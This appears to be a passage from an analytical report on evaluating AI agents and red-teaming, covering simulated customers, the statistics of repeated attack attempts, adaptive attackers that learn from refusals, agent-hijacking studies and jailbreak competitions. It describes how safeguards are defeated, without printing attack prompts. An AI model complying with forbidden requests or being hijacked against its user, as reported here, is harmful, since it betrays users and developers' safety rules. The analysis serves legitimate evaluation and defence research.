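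Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck. An agent that normally succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, which makes the task look impossible. This kind of luck doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks with the same simulator. Still, the 60% and 39% figures each come from only three tasks.

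The result also depends on which simulator and which people take part. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. With people, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated rate can't be right for both groups. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failures to the customer when the customer was a person, and 40% when it was a simulator. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's errors and neglect how it handles misunderstandings.

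Both studies compared how simulators and people interacted with mainly one agent, so they don't show whether simulators would rank several agents the same way people would. The participants were also playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

The failures a test finds depend on how its situations are chosen, not only on how realistic they are. *AgenTest* (2026) describes a method for testing customer-service agents that identifies the business rules they should follow and constructs situations in which they might break them, such as a customer asking to change someone else's reservation. In 278 runs, the method found an average of 20 bugs in agents built on one model and 28 in agents built on another, compared with 5 and 8 in the same number of runs on a standard benchmark's tasks. However, even its full set of tests missed 20 of the 26 bugs that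 other approaches found with the first model and 25 of the 49 they found with the second.

### What a pass and a failure establish

In red-teaming, testers try to draw out behavior that a model's developer has forbidden. One genuine failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because it proves that the model can behave this way.

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection, and a model refuses them all. If 1% of the prompts in the collection could get the model to comply, it would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% would succeed. But this limit applies only to prompts from that collection, each tried once. It doesn't apply to prompts that someone writes after studying the model. Similarly, testing an agent against a panel of game partners doesn't establish an upper limit on its exploitability.

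Even a recorded failure may not be a real one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. They found that answering only one of the ten prompts about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Scoring mistakes can also create a false difference between models. In one of their examples, two models each give a forbidden answer half the time, and an automatic judge scores 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge makes different kinds of mistake with each model, so their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

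### Trying again

An attacker needs only one success and can usually try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in 100. A model could therefore pass the 300-prompt test and still be more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who makes 100 attempts.

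An *attack success rate*, the usual measure in red-teaming, means little without the number of attempts per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, a prompt in effect counted as a success if any of 392 answers complied, while the second was allowed only one answer per prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%.

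They also tested repetition alone by giving Llama 2 7B, an old model, each of the 160 prompts 50 times, unchanged, at a setting that made its answers vary. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 specialized attack methods.

The formula overstates the effect of repetition if the attempts aren't independent. A 1% success rate could mean that every prompt works one time in 100, or that one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times would still have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once.

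Real agents seem to fall somewhere in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers hijacking attacks, which try to make an agent act against its user. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% when testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried it 25 times. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have worked. Some of the attacks must therefore have had a much smaller chance, or none.

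### Attackers who learn from refusals

Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from them, and later attempts become more likely to succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts each time. The attacker could see the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defending model started afresh on every attempt.

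| Defending model | Failed on the first attempt | Failed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, Gemini would have failed within 15 attempts about 14% of the time. For the other two models, a chance of about 0.6% per attempt would be enough to produce the figures, and at that rate all 315 first attempts against each model could well have been unsuccessful.

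A separate experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence. Attackers that could see their past attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while attackers without this record never succeeded, although they also had 15 attempts. In another experiment, letting the defending model remember earlier attempts lowered the attack success rate from 57% to 31%.

Three other studies compare fixed tests with attacks that people or programs adapted to the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared stored prompts with a system in which one model writes each new test based on earlier results. The table gives the failure rates for some of their targets.

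| Source | Target | Fixed tests | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defenses that add wording to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A model trained to resist known attacks | 2% | 96% |
| CAISI | Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | 0% to 5.5% | 8% to 77% |

Most of the 12 defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study had near-zero failure rates in their developers' own tests, but most failed more than 90% of the time under adaptive attack, and one of the more resistant ones failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power and chose an attack to suit each defense, so the results show that the defenses can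 fail, but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best fail to prove a defense broken, and can never prove it robust.

CAISI's testers developed the attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measured the 81% success rate on others, so the result is unlikely to come just from tailoring the attacks to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

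Zhang and colleagues' comparison is broader but harder to interpret. Every model with figures for both methods failed more often under adaptive testing than on stored prompts. However, one part of the study used 1,000 adaptive rounds but only 76 stored cases. The tests of tool-using agents were closer in size, with 3,200 adaptive rounds and 3,254 stored cases. In those tests, the models almost never failed on the stored prompts, but every model failed at a substantial rate under adaptive testing.

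The system runs more of its tests wherever it has already found a weakness. In one run, 67% of the tests after an initial scan went to the two weakest categories. The adaptive rates therefore do not estimate how often the models would fail in use. The adaptive tests also covered unsupported claims and needless refusals, which many of the stored prompts were not written to bring out, so some of the increase comes from testing for more kinds of failure.

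A success rate can also depend heavily on which attempts are counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. The organizers then built a test set from this data, and its attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

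If every model fails eventually, the effort needed to make it fail is more informative than a pass or fail. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time that the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Davies leads the institute's red team, which needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

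### What fixed prompts do better

Hours of expert effort are hard to compare across teams because experts differ, and so do automated attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Kimi K2.6, the average failure rate was 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tests and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. A company that used a better test writer for each new version of its model could conclude that the model was getting less safe when only the tests had improved. Using a fixed set of tests, the same number of attempts and the same judge would let it compare the models themselves.

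A fixed set also has known coverage. Anyone can read the 160 prompts, see that there are ten for each kind of violation, and object that some prompts are harmless. An adaptive search may barely test an area where its first few attempts found nothing.

The best use of a limited testing budget depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues that adaptive testing suits the search for rare, serious failures, but that testing many items a few times each can give the most precise estimate of an average. Fixed sets are also easy to rerun. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as slow, costly and inconsistent, and notes that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible in the next.

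The comparison is fair only if the prompts suit all the models. Jain and colleagues recorded the prompts from 62 successful attacks and replayed them unchanged. The prompts worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. As with any transcript replayed on another model, they had been written in reply to the original one. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI also found in its competition data that attacks that had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test set built from attacks on a weak model can therefore make a stronger one look almost perfect.

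Fixed prompt sets also lose value once they are public. A model may recognize the prompts as a test, and developers can train against them. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero failure rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.
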